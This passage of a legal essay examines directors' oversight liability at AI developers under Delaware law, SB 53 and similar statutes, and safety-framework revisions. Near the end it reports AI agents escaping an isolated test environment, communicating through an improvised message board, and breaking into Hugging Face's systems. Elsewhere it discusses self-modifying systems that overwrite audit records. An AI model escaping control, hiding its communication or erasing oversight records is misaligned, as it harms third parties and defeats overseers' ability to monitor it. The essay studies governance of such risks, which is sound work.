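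The line is less sharp than that quotation suggests. Zurn quotes one ruling under which ignored warnings must concern obvious legal violations, and another under which it is enough that the company was "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". In the SolarWinds case, Glasscock did not rule out liability for business risk alone, but he knew of no Delaware ruling that had imposed it. Zurn repeated his remark in 2026 and cited no such ruling.

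### A broken promise with no statute behind it

Suppose the imagined developer had its accident in 2025. Its framework promised outside testing before every release, and the board knowingly skipped the tests to keep a launch date. Stockholders could call this reckless. The directors would answer that no law required the tests and that launch dates, like Boeing's production targets, are business decisions. If criminals had used the model in an attack, the directors could also cite Glasscock's view that, without a statutory duty, how much effort a company puts into preventing crimes by outsiders is a question of business risk. He was discussing crimes against the company itself, so the comparison is imperfect, but the directors would probably win.

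*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry weight in American negligence law, because courts look at reasonable practice and not only at common practice. It cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for having no working radio receiver on board, although few tugs carried one. People injured by a model might likewise use a developer's framework to show what reasonable care would have involved. That argument concerns the company's carelessness, not its directors' bad faith.

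A developer that told investors it was following its framework when it was not could also be sued under securities law, which forbids misleading investors. Boeing's stockholders brought such a suit in a federal court in Virginia, and their claims survived a motion to dismiss, even though the oversight claims later failed in Delaware.

Agreements with public authorities are harder to classify. Boeing's 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors was not a statute, yet Zurn considered whether the directors had ignored warnings that Boeing was breaching it. OpenAI stockholders could cite this to argue that the conditions the company accepted from two attorneys general in 2025 are more than voluntary promises.

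### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, places its main duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from control.

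The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the review before a release or extensive internal use, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the response to incidents. Another is internal governance, meaning the practices that ensure the company carries out the rest. The statute sets no thresholds or safeguards itself, and it does not mention a board committee.

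Several further duties apply to a large developer:

- It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months.
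- It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

A company that breaks any of these rules on documents, incident reports and statements, or fails to comply with its framework, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's attorney general can sue for it.

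The requirement most directly relevant to a first-prong claim is in SB 53's amendments to California's Labor Code. Large developers must give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous channel for reporting dangers or breaches. The company must share those reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director an employee has accused. Boeing's directors had no such channel before the 737 MAX crashes. Google's and Meta's frameworks do not provide one either, but both companies are almost certainly large enough for the California rule to apply.

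This gives a board some regular information by law, though only what employees choose to report. In a group of companies, the information may also go to the wrong board. The duty is to report to the directors of the "large frontier developer", defined as the person that trained the model. If a subsidiary trained it, the parent could argue that the reports need only go to the subsidiary's directors, while the parent's stockholders would be suing the parent's board.

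The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

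New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, at the end of 2025. An amending law brought it closer to California's law. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported that the amendment was signed in March. Large developers will need a framework that they review at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

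Illinois added outside audits, an idea that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act copies most of California's framework duties, including the duty to comply. From 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, on any material deviations and on its internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

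| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Employees' reports to directors | Every quarter | Not required | Every quarter |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

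MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final New York act left out third-party audits and whistleblower protections.

The Illinois audit could become the most valuable document in a stockholder suit, because an outside auditor will have compared the company's conduct with its framework, and part of the result will be public. The act does not require the auditor to report to the board, but directors who never asked for the audit would struggle to explain why, since anyone could read the published version.

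The European Union's route is less direct. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers arising from what those models can do. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Those that sign its safety chapter commit to allocating responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation and giving the people responsible enough resources. They can meet the first commitment partly by assigning oversight to a committee of the company's management body, such as a risk or audit committee, or to a suitable independent body. This provision is closer to what Delaware judges look for than anything in the three American statutes. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

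Departing from the code is not automatically illegal, because a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models that break the Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, this power began in August 2026.

A federal law could still displace the American state statutes. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress does not appear to have passed a law that overrides the three state statutes. If it did so without imposing a similar duty, following a framework would again be largely a matter of business risk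 for later conduct.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press and *Forbes*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

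On paper, the accord is more useful to a board than SB 53 because it calls for a safety committee, which no American state requires a developer to have. A company that forms a committee and uses it will have better evidence of a good-faith effort under the first prong. A company that signs the accord but never forms the committee breaks no law, so its stockholders could not treat the failure as illegal conduct. They could still use the signature to argue that the directors knew how a board should oversee this danger, much as Boeing's stockholders used an email about Medtronic's board meetings.

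California's SB 53 may give the accord some indirect force. A developer that falsely announced it had the promised controls could be making a misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk, which the law prohibits. Under SB 53, non-binding federal guidance can also become binding on a developer that chooses to follow it in place of the state's rules. This applies only to incident reporting, so it could not make the accord's provisions on auditors and committees binding.

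### Does every departure now break the law?

The text of SB 53 supports a strict reading. A large developer must comply with its framework, and one that "fails to comply" is subject to a penalty. The good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not departures from the framework. Since the penalty depends on severity, even a minor departure seems to count as a violation. On this reading, a judge only has to decide whether the company promised a safeguard and failed to apply it, not whether the safeguard was wise. That is close to the black-and-white question Zurn described.

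A developer accused of breaching its own framework has several possible defences. It writes the rules it must follow, so a framework that says the company "may" commission outside tests leaves it free not to. Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and ignoring a recommendation is not a failure to comply. The duty also covers only catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, so a promise about privacy or copyright in the same document would fall outside it.

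The power to amend creates a larger gap. A developer has 30 days to publish a material change, and SB 53 does not expressly require it to wait before acting on the new version. A company could loosen its framework, release a model the next day and publish its reasons three weeks later. It would argue that it had complied with the framework in force on the day of the release. California's attorney general could reply that a company must comply with the published version until it publishes another. No court appears to have settled the point. The second reading better fits the statute's purpose of informing the public, but the text allows both.

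Illinois auditors will report on "substantial" compliance and "material" deviations, which suggests some tolerance for small lapses. The law's penalty clause has no such qualifiers, so a small lapse may still be unlawful even if the auditors tolerate it.

Even a clear violation by the company does not establish bad faith by its directors. Zurn quotes an earlier ruling on the gulf between "imperfect compliance and purposeful lawbreaking", and the stockholders' case failed despite the FAA's allegations after the door plug blowout. Directors who relied on lawyers' advice about an ambiguous clause, for example, would probably not have known that the company was breaking the law.

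The violation must also be connected to the harm. If the imagined developer published a risk summary late and its model later broke into other firms' systems, the late summary would do little to support a stockholder claim. A skipped test for hacking ability that the developer had promised to run would support one much better. The accident might not count as a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt and the damage may have been below $1 billion. Skipping the test would still be a violation, because the duty to comply with the framework applies whether or not anyone is harmed.

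The statute therefore matters most when the directors know about a departure from the framework. If staff skipped the test and hid it, the directors have much the same defence as before. If the committee learned of the omission and ordered the test, a slow or clumsy correction would still be a good-faith effort. But if the committee knew that the framework required the test, and approved the release without running the test or changing the framework, the directors could no longer call this a business decision, as they probably could have before 2026.

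SB 53 does not give stockholders a right to sue, and Illinois expressly rules out private suits under its act. This should not block an oversight claim, which rests on the directors' duties under Delaware law. Both statutes also preserve remedies under existing law. In practice, the claim is hard to prove if the attorney general has taken no action, because stockholders must then persuade a Delaware judge that the company broke a California statute that few courts, if any, have interpreted.

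### Whether a $1 million penalty matters

For the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Defence lawyers could argue from this low cap that the legislature did not regard a departure from the framework as serious. They could cite a ruling, quoted by Zurn, that oversight liability requires legal violations "so obvious and material that disregarding them amounts to bad faith". Total penalties could be higher than the cap suggests, because SB 53 does not specify how to count violations.

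Directors might owe more than the amount of the penalty, since the company's losses after a serious accident would also include settlements, investigations and lost customers. In the imagined case those losses total several hundred million dollars, however much California collects in penalties. If a violation led only to a fine, stockholders would have little to recover and so little reason to sue.

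Directors also cannot break the law just because the fine is small. The Massey ruling held that a director cannot be loyal to a Delaware corporation while "knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law", and it made no exception for profitable violations with low penalties. Suppose a slide in the committee's papers compared a $1 million penalty with the revenue from releasing a model a month early, and the directors then approved the release. The slide would be strong evidence that they knew the release was illegal.

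## Weakening, bypassing or under-resourcing a framework

A developer can undermine its own safety framework in three ways, which critics often treat as one failing. It can loosen the document so that it promises less, depart from a promise that still stands, or leave the promise in place but provide too little staff, computing power or monitoring to carry it out. On a first-prong claim, a judge would want to know who made the choice, whether the directors heard about it, and whether information about the risk still reached them afterwards.

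### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025, set out how it would keep that commitment. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic had ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the weakness was in security, delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would also pause training any equally capable model until the required security was in place.

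Version 3.0 replaced this on 24 February 2026. It commits Anthropic to delay development and release in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and it must match them before going ahead.

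| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards not ready | Temporary measures, then withdrawal, deletion or a pause in training | Delay promised only in the two situations above |
| Rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the government to act | Anthropic keeps to its own plans and treats stricter standards as recommendations for the whole industry |
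| When the board hears the executives' decision | Before training or deployment goes ahead under the stronger safeguards | Promptly after they approve a Risk Report |
| Reports to the board on breaches | Prompt notice of breaches posing material risk, regular updates on substantial cases | Prompt notice of substantiated breaches posing material safety risk, quarterly updates on all reports |
| Approval of changes to the policy | Board, after consulting the Trust | Board, after consulting the Trust |

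A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework already allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival was crossing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Version 3.0 turned that exception into the general approach.

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post published the same day. Its thresholds had proved much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, partly because more powerful models appeared before such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. The company cited a report by the research organisation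 RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

The new policy also argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. According to the news site Semafor, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

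In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything, and asked why other companies should commit to what Anthropic would not. Anthropic's later edits partly address these criticisms. In April, it noted on its page of policy versions that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit (Anthropic, 2026). By July, in version 3.4, it said it "would strongly consider" pausing even in cases the policy did not cover. But a promise to consider pausing is much weaker than a promise to pause, so the critics are right that the public lost something.

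Stockholders would find it hard to build a first-prong claim on that loss. The board had to approve version 3.0, and Semafor reports that a board member publicly defended the new approach as more flexible than binding the company in advance. Under it, directors were still due to receive regular reports on risks and breaches. They lost the advance notice that version 2.2 gave them when executives decided to proceed with a model that needed the stronger safeguards, but under the General Motors ruling that complaint is only an argument for a better system.

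### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in December 2023 and described it as a living document. In April 2025 it replaced the framework with a second version. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model it rated above medium risk. Under the new version, according to Fortune, OpenAI would consider releasing a high-risk model once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

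OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category under the framework. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would concentrate on frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, and argued that persuasion did not fit that definition. It said it would handle political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

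In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's reasoning on persuasion unpersuasive. He conceded that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI. The framework's first version, he noted, described critical risk in this category as content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief, and a danger of that size is hard to describe as less than severe.

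The 2026 changes are harder to classify. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, most of which dated from 2023. It also said it was adding stronger monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development. A month before the announcement, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

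A company that rewrites a threshold as its models reach it could be correcting a poorly informed rule or moving a limit that had become inconvenient, and the new text alone may not show which. OpenAI's directors would be best placed to defend themselves if their board papers contained the old threshold, the test results, the proposed wording and the strongest objections to it.

### Why an informed vote leaves the reporting system intact

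Delaware's oversight duty does not require directors to keep a particular safeguard. Suppose managers propose dropping a pledge to pause, the safety committee hears from staff who oppose the change, and the full board votes for it. Outsiders may think the decision reckless, but the reporting system served its purpose because the information reached the directors and they acted on it. As long as no law requires the safeguard, the choice between a strict rule and a flexible one is a business judgment.

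Directors are in a different position when managers conceal a change to the framework. Suppose the head of testing quietly raises the score at which a model counts as dangerous. Directors then read in the next quarterly report that no model crossed the threshold, and they are reassured because they have the old threshold in mind. In Boeing (2021), Zurn reasoned that directors can take silence as good news only if somebody has to report bad news. In this example the reports still arrive on schedule, but directors can no longer rely on them.

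Directors are not liable merely because managers hid a threshold change from them. Directors who were deceived have not knowingly ignored a duty, and the stronger claim would be against the officer who concealed the change. The directors' position is worse if they know that the framework lets managers change thresholds on their own without having to tell the board. Even then, one gap in a system falls well short of an utter failure to have one. Requiring the board to approve every change, as Anthropic does, closes most of the gap, but an officer may not need anyone's approval to interpret an existing rule more loosely.

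An informed vote also doesn't protect directors who vote to stop receiving safety reports. Moving from quarterly to half-yearly test results would be a business judgment about how the system should work. Ending the reports at a company whose models have already broken into other firms' systems would look like conscious disregard of duty under the first prong. Stockholders could cite the board's resolution as evidence that the directors knew they were neglecting safety, which Blue Bell's stockholders had to ask the court to infer.

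Boards can also loosen a framework without understanding the changes they approve. An exculpation clause usually protects directors from damages for such carelessness, but they are at greater risk if they had reason to distrust whoever drafted the changes. Kandi's audit committee faced an oversight claim for letting managers write the rules for transactions they had already misreported.

### Departing from a framework that still stands

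In the 2026 litigation between Elon Musk and OpenAI, a witness testified that a GPT-4 model was released in India without the company's internal safety review. Accounts differ on which version it was, which matters because OpenAI published its first framework only in December 2023. A release before that date could have bypassed an internal procedure, but not a published framework. Musk's case was not an oversight claim, so the court did not have to decide what OpenAI's directors knew under Delaware's oversight test.

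A stockholder relying on such a release would need to show more than the missing review, because the claim concerns the board's effort, not whether staff followed company rules. If the company had a procedure for telling directors about skipped reviews and someone ignored it, Delaware courts would not infer bad faith from that one failure. If it had no such procedure, and directors learned of the release only because an employee happened to mention it, the facts would resemble those at Boeing before 2019, when the board heard about safety only if the chief executive chose to raise it.

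In October 2024, Anthropic reported several lapses from its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had completed one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline and had replaced the tasks it had specified for testing whether models could work autonomously. Some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area had not been designed to confirm the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk.

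None of this would support a first-prong claim. The company looked for its own departures, found them and published them, which suggests that the monitoring worked, though the directors would still need papers showing that they received the findings. Anthropic's next step is more open to criticism, because it relaxed a deadline it had missed. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. If the board knew about the missed deadline when it approved the new one, however, it made an informed decision to loosen the rule.

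A departure from a framework may also break California's SB 53, but the document that binds the company is not necessarily its best-known one. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says in it that separate compliance frameworks cover laws such as SB 53. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet California and European Union requirements. The company kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond current law.

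Stockholders who found that a developer had skipped a test would therefore need to check which document contains the promise to run it. If the promise appears only in the voluntary policy, the directors could argue that skipping the test was still a business decision. Stockholders could answer that the developer wrote and published both documents to describe how it manages catastrophic risk, and that letting a company keep its stricter promises in the unenforceable one would defeat the statute's purpose. No court appears to have ruled on this. The directors seem to have the better argument when the company clearly labelled the promise as voluntary, but their argument seems weaker when the compliance document incorporates the voluntary policy by reference.

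### Choosing not to pay for monitoring

Frameworks rarely state how many people or how much computing power a safeguard needs. In version 2.2 of its policy, however, Anthropic expected that meeting its stronger security standard would require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. A director could have asked every quarter what share of employees did this work, and a stockholder could have compared that share with the estimate. Version 3.0 contains no such estimate, although the Responsible Scaling Officer must still oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources".

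Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post from March 2026, argues that leaving safety work without resources can make bad faith easier to show. The post concerns AI systems that make lasting changes to their own code, models or training with little human approval, and get better at doing so with each round. Such a system can overwrite the records that connect its behaviour to a decision and a responsible person, leaving managers with nothing to audit and therefore nothing to report to the directors.

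According to the post, companies choose this outcome when they switch off tamper-proof logs to gain speed, leave out human approval of changes, or let models deploy their own code. The post takes the motive from guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which describes thorough monitoring as expensive, computationally demanding and dependent on experts who are hard to hire. A company that forgoes monitoring for those reasons has made a rational economic decision, so the failure is deliberate rather than careless. The post concludes that this makes bad faith "tractable rather than speculative".

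A company's deliberate decision not to fund a safeguard does not by itself show that its directors acted in bad faith. It does expose a weakness in the usual defence. Stockholders normally struggle to show that directors did more than overlook a problem, and a company that considered the cost of a safeguard and declined to pay for it did not overlook it. But all budgets involve deliberate choices, and bad faith requires directors to know that they are neglecting a duty. A director can refuse a request for money while honestly believing that the remaining controls are adequate. An engineering manager may also have made the decision without telling the board.

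The post treats NIST's guidance as evidence of recognised practice, not as law, and concedes that a board does not breach its duty merely by lacking a particular control. A governance failure alone does not amount to bad faith. In the post's strongest case, advisers tell the directors that specific design choices will make the system impossible to monitor, and the directors go ahead without requiring adequate controls.

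Boeing (2026) is the best test of the broader argument because it involved a shortage of experienced staff. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs. Zurn still classed the inexperienced workforce as a business risk, and noted that managers had regularly told the board about their training efforts. On this reasoning, an AI developer's directors could know that the safety team was too small, hear each quarter about plans to enlarge it, and still have acted in good faith if the team missed something.

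The post also relies on a 2020 ruling about the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen. A subsidiary had illegally repackaged cancer drugs, and according to the post the board ignored years of warnings, including a Justice Department subpoena, before the company paid $885 million in penalties. Because that case concerned an illegal business and the warnings about it, it gives little support to the idea that saving money on monitoring is itself a sign of bad faith.

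The argument is strongest when the company saves money by not collecting information the board needs. Suppose the safety team asks for $40 million to log what models do during internal use, and explains that without the logs nobody could tell the directors whether a model had escaped its test environment. If managers reject the request and the board never hears of it, the directors have probably not acted in bad faith, though the managers may have neglected their own oversight duties. If the directors approve half the money and ask for regular reports on what remains unmonitored, they have made a business judgment. But if they refuse all of it, ask for no alternative and let the company keep using the models, stockholders would have direct evidence, which Blue Bell's stockholders lacked, that the board knew it could not monitor a central risk and accepted that.

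An increase in safety spending after an incident helps stockholders less than they might hope. After the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios, OpenAI said it would add monitoring across its development process and devote more computing power to understanding how its models reason and act. It described the measures as part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach. Stockholders could call them an admission that earlier monitoring was inadequate, but Delaware judges would probably see an improved system and ask what the directors knew before the improvement.

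The post advises company lawyers to present self-improving AI to the board as a safety and compliance obligation, because directors who treat it as an efficiency project would look more like SolarWinds' directors, who won. According to the post, a board has a bad faith problem only if it was told about SB 53's requirements and ignored them, while a board that nobody told has a governance problem. Taken alone, this distinction would reward directors whose lawyers say nothing. The first prong should limit that reward, because directors who know that a risk is central to the company cannot simply wait for someone to mention it.

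### Massey and the race to release

An explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Stockholders accused the directors of allowing the company to put profit ahead of mine-safety law. Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, considered their claims in *In re Massey Energy Co.* (2011) while deciding whether to block the company's sale to a competitor. He let the sale go ahead, but thought the stockholders had a plausible case that the directors had acted in bad faith.

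Unlike the usual oversight claim, a Massey claim can be brought against directors who received and understood every report. Zurn writes in Boeing (2026) that a chief executive who "knowingly flouted" mine-safety laws dominated Massey's board, and that the company was openly aggressive towards its regulators and consciously put miners at risk to cut costs. Zurn also quotes another judge's summary that Massey's leaders had "made a business out of breaking the law".

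Boeing's stockholders tried to fit the company's production targets into this pattern, but Zurn thought they made the argument half-heartedly. They never claimed that the targets were illegal, and they did not allege the defiant relationship with regulators seen at Massey. To accept their theory, she would have had to infer from general safety risks and a later accident that the directors knew the schedule was unlawful.

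The company's records also contained some evidence in the directors' favour. In April 2022, managers forecast that Boeing would be building 38 of its 737 MAX aircraft a month by the end of the year. By December they had rated staffing, quality, suppliers and factory health as yellow or red risks and moved the date to the middle of 2023. Boeing sometimes delayed production increases when a defect or a regulator's order required it. Zurn interpreted this as the board adjusting its plans to what it learned. The stockholders also claimed that directors and officers had unjustly earned bonuses tied to the targets, but they conceded that this claim depended on the oversight claim, and it failed too.

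A launch date for an AI model is a production target in the same sense. Directors may approve an ambitious date because a competitor is about to release a similar model, and bonuses for meeting the date would be evidence of a motive but not of a crime. If the date slips whenever testing runs late, the case closely resembles Boeing. OpenAI could point to its August 2026 statement that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) intended for deployment and was holding back its largest planned training run of that kind.

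A case looks more like Massey when the company can meet its schedule only by breaking a binding rule. Suppose a developer's statutory framework requires outside testing for hacking ability before each release. The tests take six weeks, and the chief executive wants to launch in two. Staff tell the directors that the tests cannot be finished by then. If the directors keep the date and leave the framework unchanged, they have knowingly chosen a plan that breaks the law to earn money sooner. Zurn's objection in Boeing, that nobody claimed the targets were illegal, would not apply.

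One such release would violate the principle in Massey, but the conduct would be less extreme than in that case. Courts have described the claim as one of persistent defiance, so a judge might hesitate to apply it to a single launch, particularly if the board had ordered the tests to be run immediately afterwards. Stockholders would have a much stronger case if the company skipped the tests for one model after another, told staff not to record the omissions, or gave California misleading reports about them.

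The directors in the example could reduce their legal risk by amending the framework to drop the outside tests before the launch. Under OpenAI's 2025 revision, for instance, a rival's release can be a reason to consider releasing a model at the highest risk level. The model would be equally dangerous either way, but only a board that kept the stricter rule and knowingly broke it would face a Massey claim.

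## Safety reports as evidence against directors

A developer that follows its safety framework builds up a dated record of risks. Staff test models against the framework's thresholds, write up incidents and escalate the serious ones, and the board papers show which warnings the directors received and when. Those papers are the directors' defence to a first-prong claim, but they are also the stockholders' best evidence for a red-flag claim.

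Suppose the safety committee of the imagined AI developer read in March that a model could break into corporate networks without human help, and in April that a copy of it had reached the internet from a sealed test environment. In June the model broke into other firms' systems. Without a framework, the company might not have run the March test or written the April report, and the directors could truthfully say they never knew of the danger. They would then have to answer the charge Blue Bell's directors faced, that they had made no arrangement to find out.

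Capability thresholds make safety reports stronger evidence against directors than ordinary risk reports. Boeing's managers graded each problem as they reported it, and could call it moderate. An AI developer defines its danger levels before it has the test results, and often states what should happen when a model reaches one. So when managers report that a model has crossed a threshold, the company has already judged that such a result calls for action. Directors who did nothing would have to explain why they no longer agreed with that judgment.

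### What counts as a red flag after Boeing (2026)

Boeing's stockholders said that the directors had ignored "dozens" of red flags before the door plug blowout. They used ninety-five pages of their complaint to recite three years of routine reports, presentations and updates, and told the court that the list was not complete. Zurn understood them to argue that almost every update on manufacturing risk was a red flag. She objected that this could turn the volume and depth of Boeing's reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty", and she refused to penalize directors for doing what oversight law requires.

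Zurn cited two rulings in which other judges had rejected similar arguments. The 2016 ruling concerned the bank Capital One, whose stockholders had treated three and a half years of regular reports as a series of red flags. The 2021 ruling concerned the hotel company Marriott, whose stockholders had relied on updates about weak cybersecurity at Starwood, a hotel group Marriott had bought.

In her view, a red flag is a warning that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm. The need to act must be "so clear that to ignore it implies a conscious disregard of duty". Reports about an inexperienced workforce or defective parts fell far short of this standard because she treated those problems as business risk.

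The warning must also have reached the directors in enough detail for them to know what was wrong. In 2022 and 2023 Boeing's directors read in annual compliance reports that the company had received letters of investigation and notices of formal action from the FAA. According to a plea agreement that a federal court later rejected, the FAA had taken numerous actions since 2019 over Boeing's policy on removing parts. Those actions were the warning most closely related to the accident, because the blowout followed an unrecorded removal of bolts. But the stockholders did not allege that the directors knew what the notices were about, and Zurn held that nobody had shown them that warning.

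The ruling may leave directors safer with a vague report than with a precise one. A director who reads that a regulator has begun formal action can ask what it concerns, but failing to ask is usually only carelessness under Delaware law.

Even a clear warning has to resemble the harm that followed closely enough for ignoring it to have caused that harm. Boeing's board papers disclosed debris left inside aircraft, unapproved parts, poor control of tools, and alleged retaliation against employees in the unit that dealt with FAA certification. The stockholders argued that such problems make flying less safe in general, but they did not allege that any of these had contributed to the blowout, so their argument was not enough.

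Zurn called the more relevant reports "yellow flags", a term she took from the Capital One ruling. Directors learned from them about a real problem and, in many cases, what managers were doing about it, so they had less reason to think they needed to step in. Directors also have some protection when a warning is a clear red flag, because Delaware courts presume that they chose their response in good faith. Stockholders therefore gain little by showing that the response was slow or unsuccessful.

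Defence lawyers welcomed the decision. *Duty of Oversight* (Ervine, 2026) quotes a law firm that calls a documented, good-faith oversight effort a "bulwark" against liability. It adds that good records may persuade stockholders' lawyers not to sue once they have inspected them. Boeing's stockholders sued after inspecting the company's records, though the point may hold at other companies.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

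Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test of hacking ability, after escaping a test environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. On 26 August it published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

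Both documents describe warnings that staff saw weeks earlier. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next, adds that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

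| Date in 2026 | Warning | Who knew, on the published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Employees' emails about poor monitoring of models during tests | Top executives |
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team |
| 27 June | A security alert that responders traced to agents in a hacking test | Responders, who advised that the test need not stop |
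| 5 July | Signs of an administrator-level break-in at an internal software service | Incident responders and the leaders in charge of them |

The people who responded on 27 June had worked out that agents were using the software service as a message board. But OpenAI reports that neither the board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders handling the new incident on 5 July. They had the service rebuilt and removed the credentials that agents had exploited. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

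OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary it wrote that they "should have". Stockholders would quote the summary. Both statements are judgments the company made in August with hindsight, and they do not show what any director thought in June.

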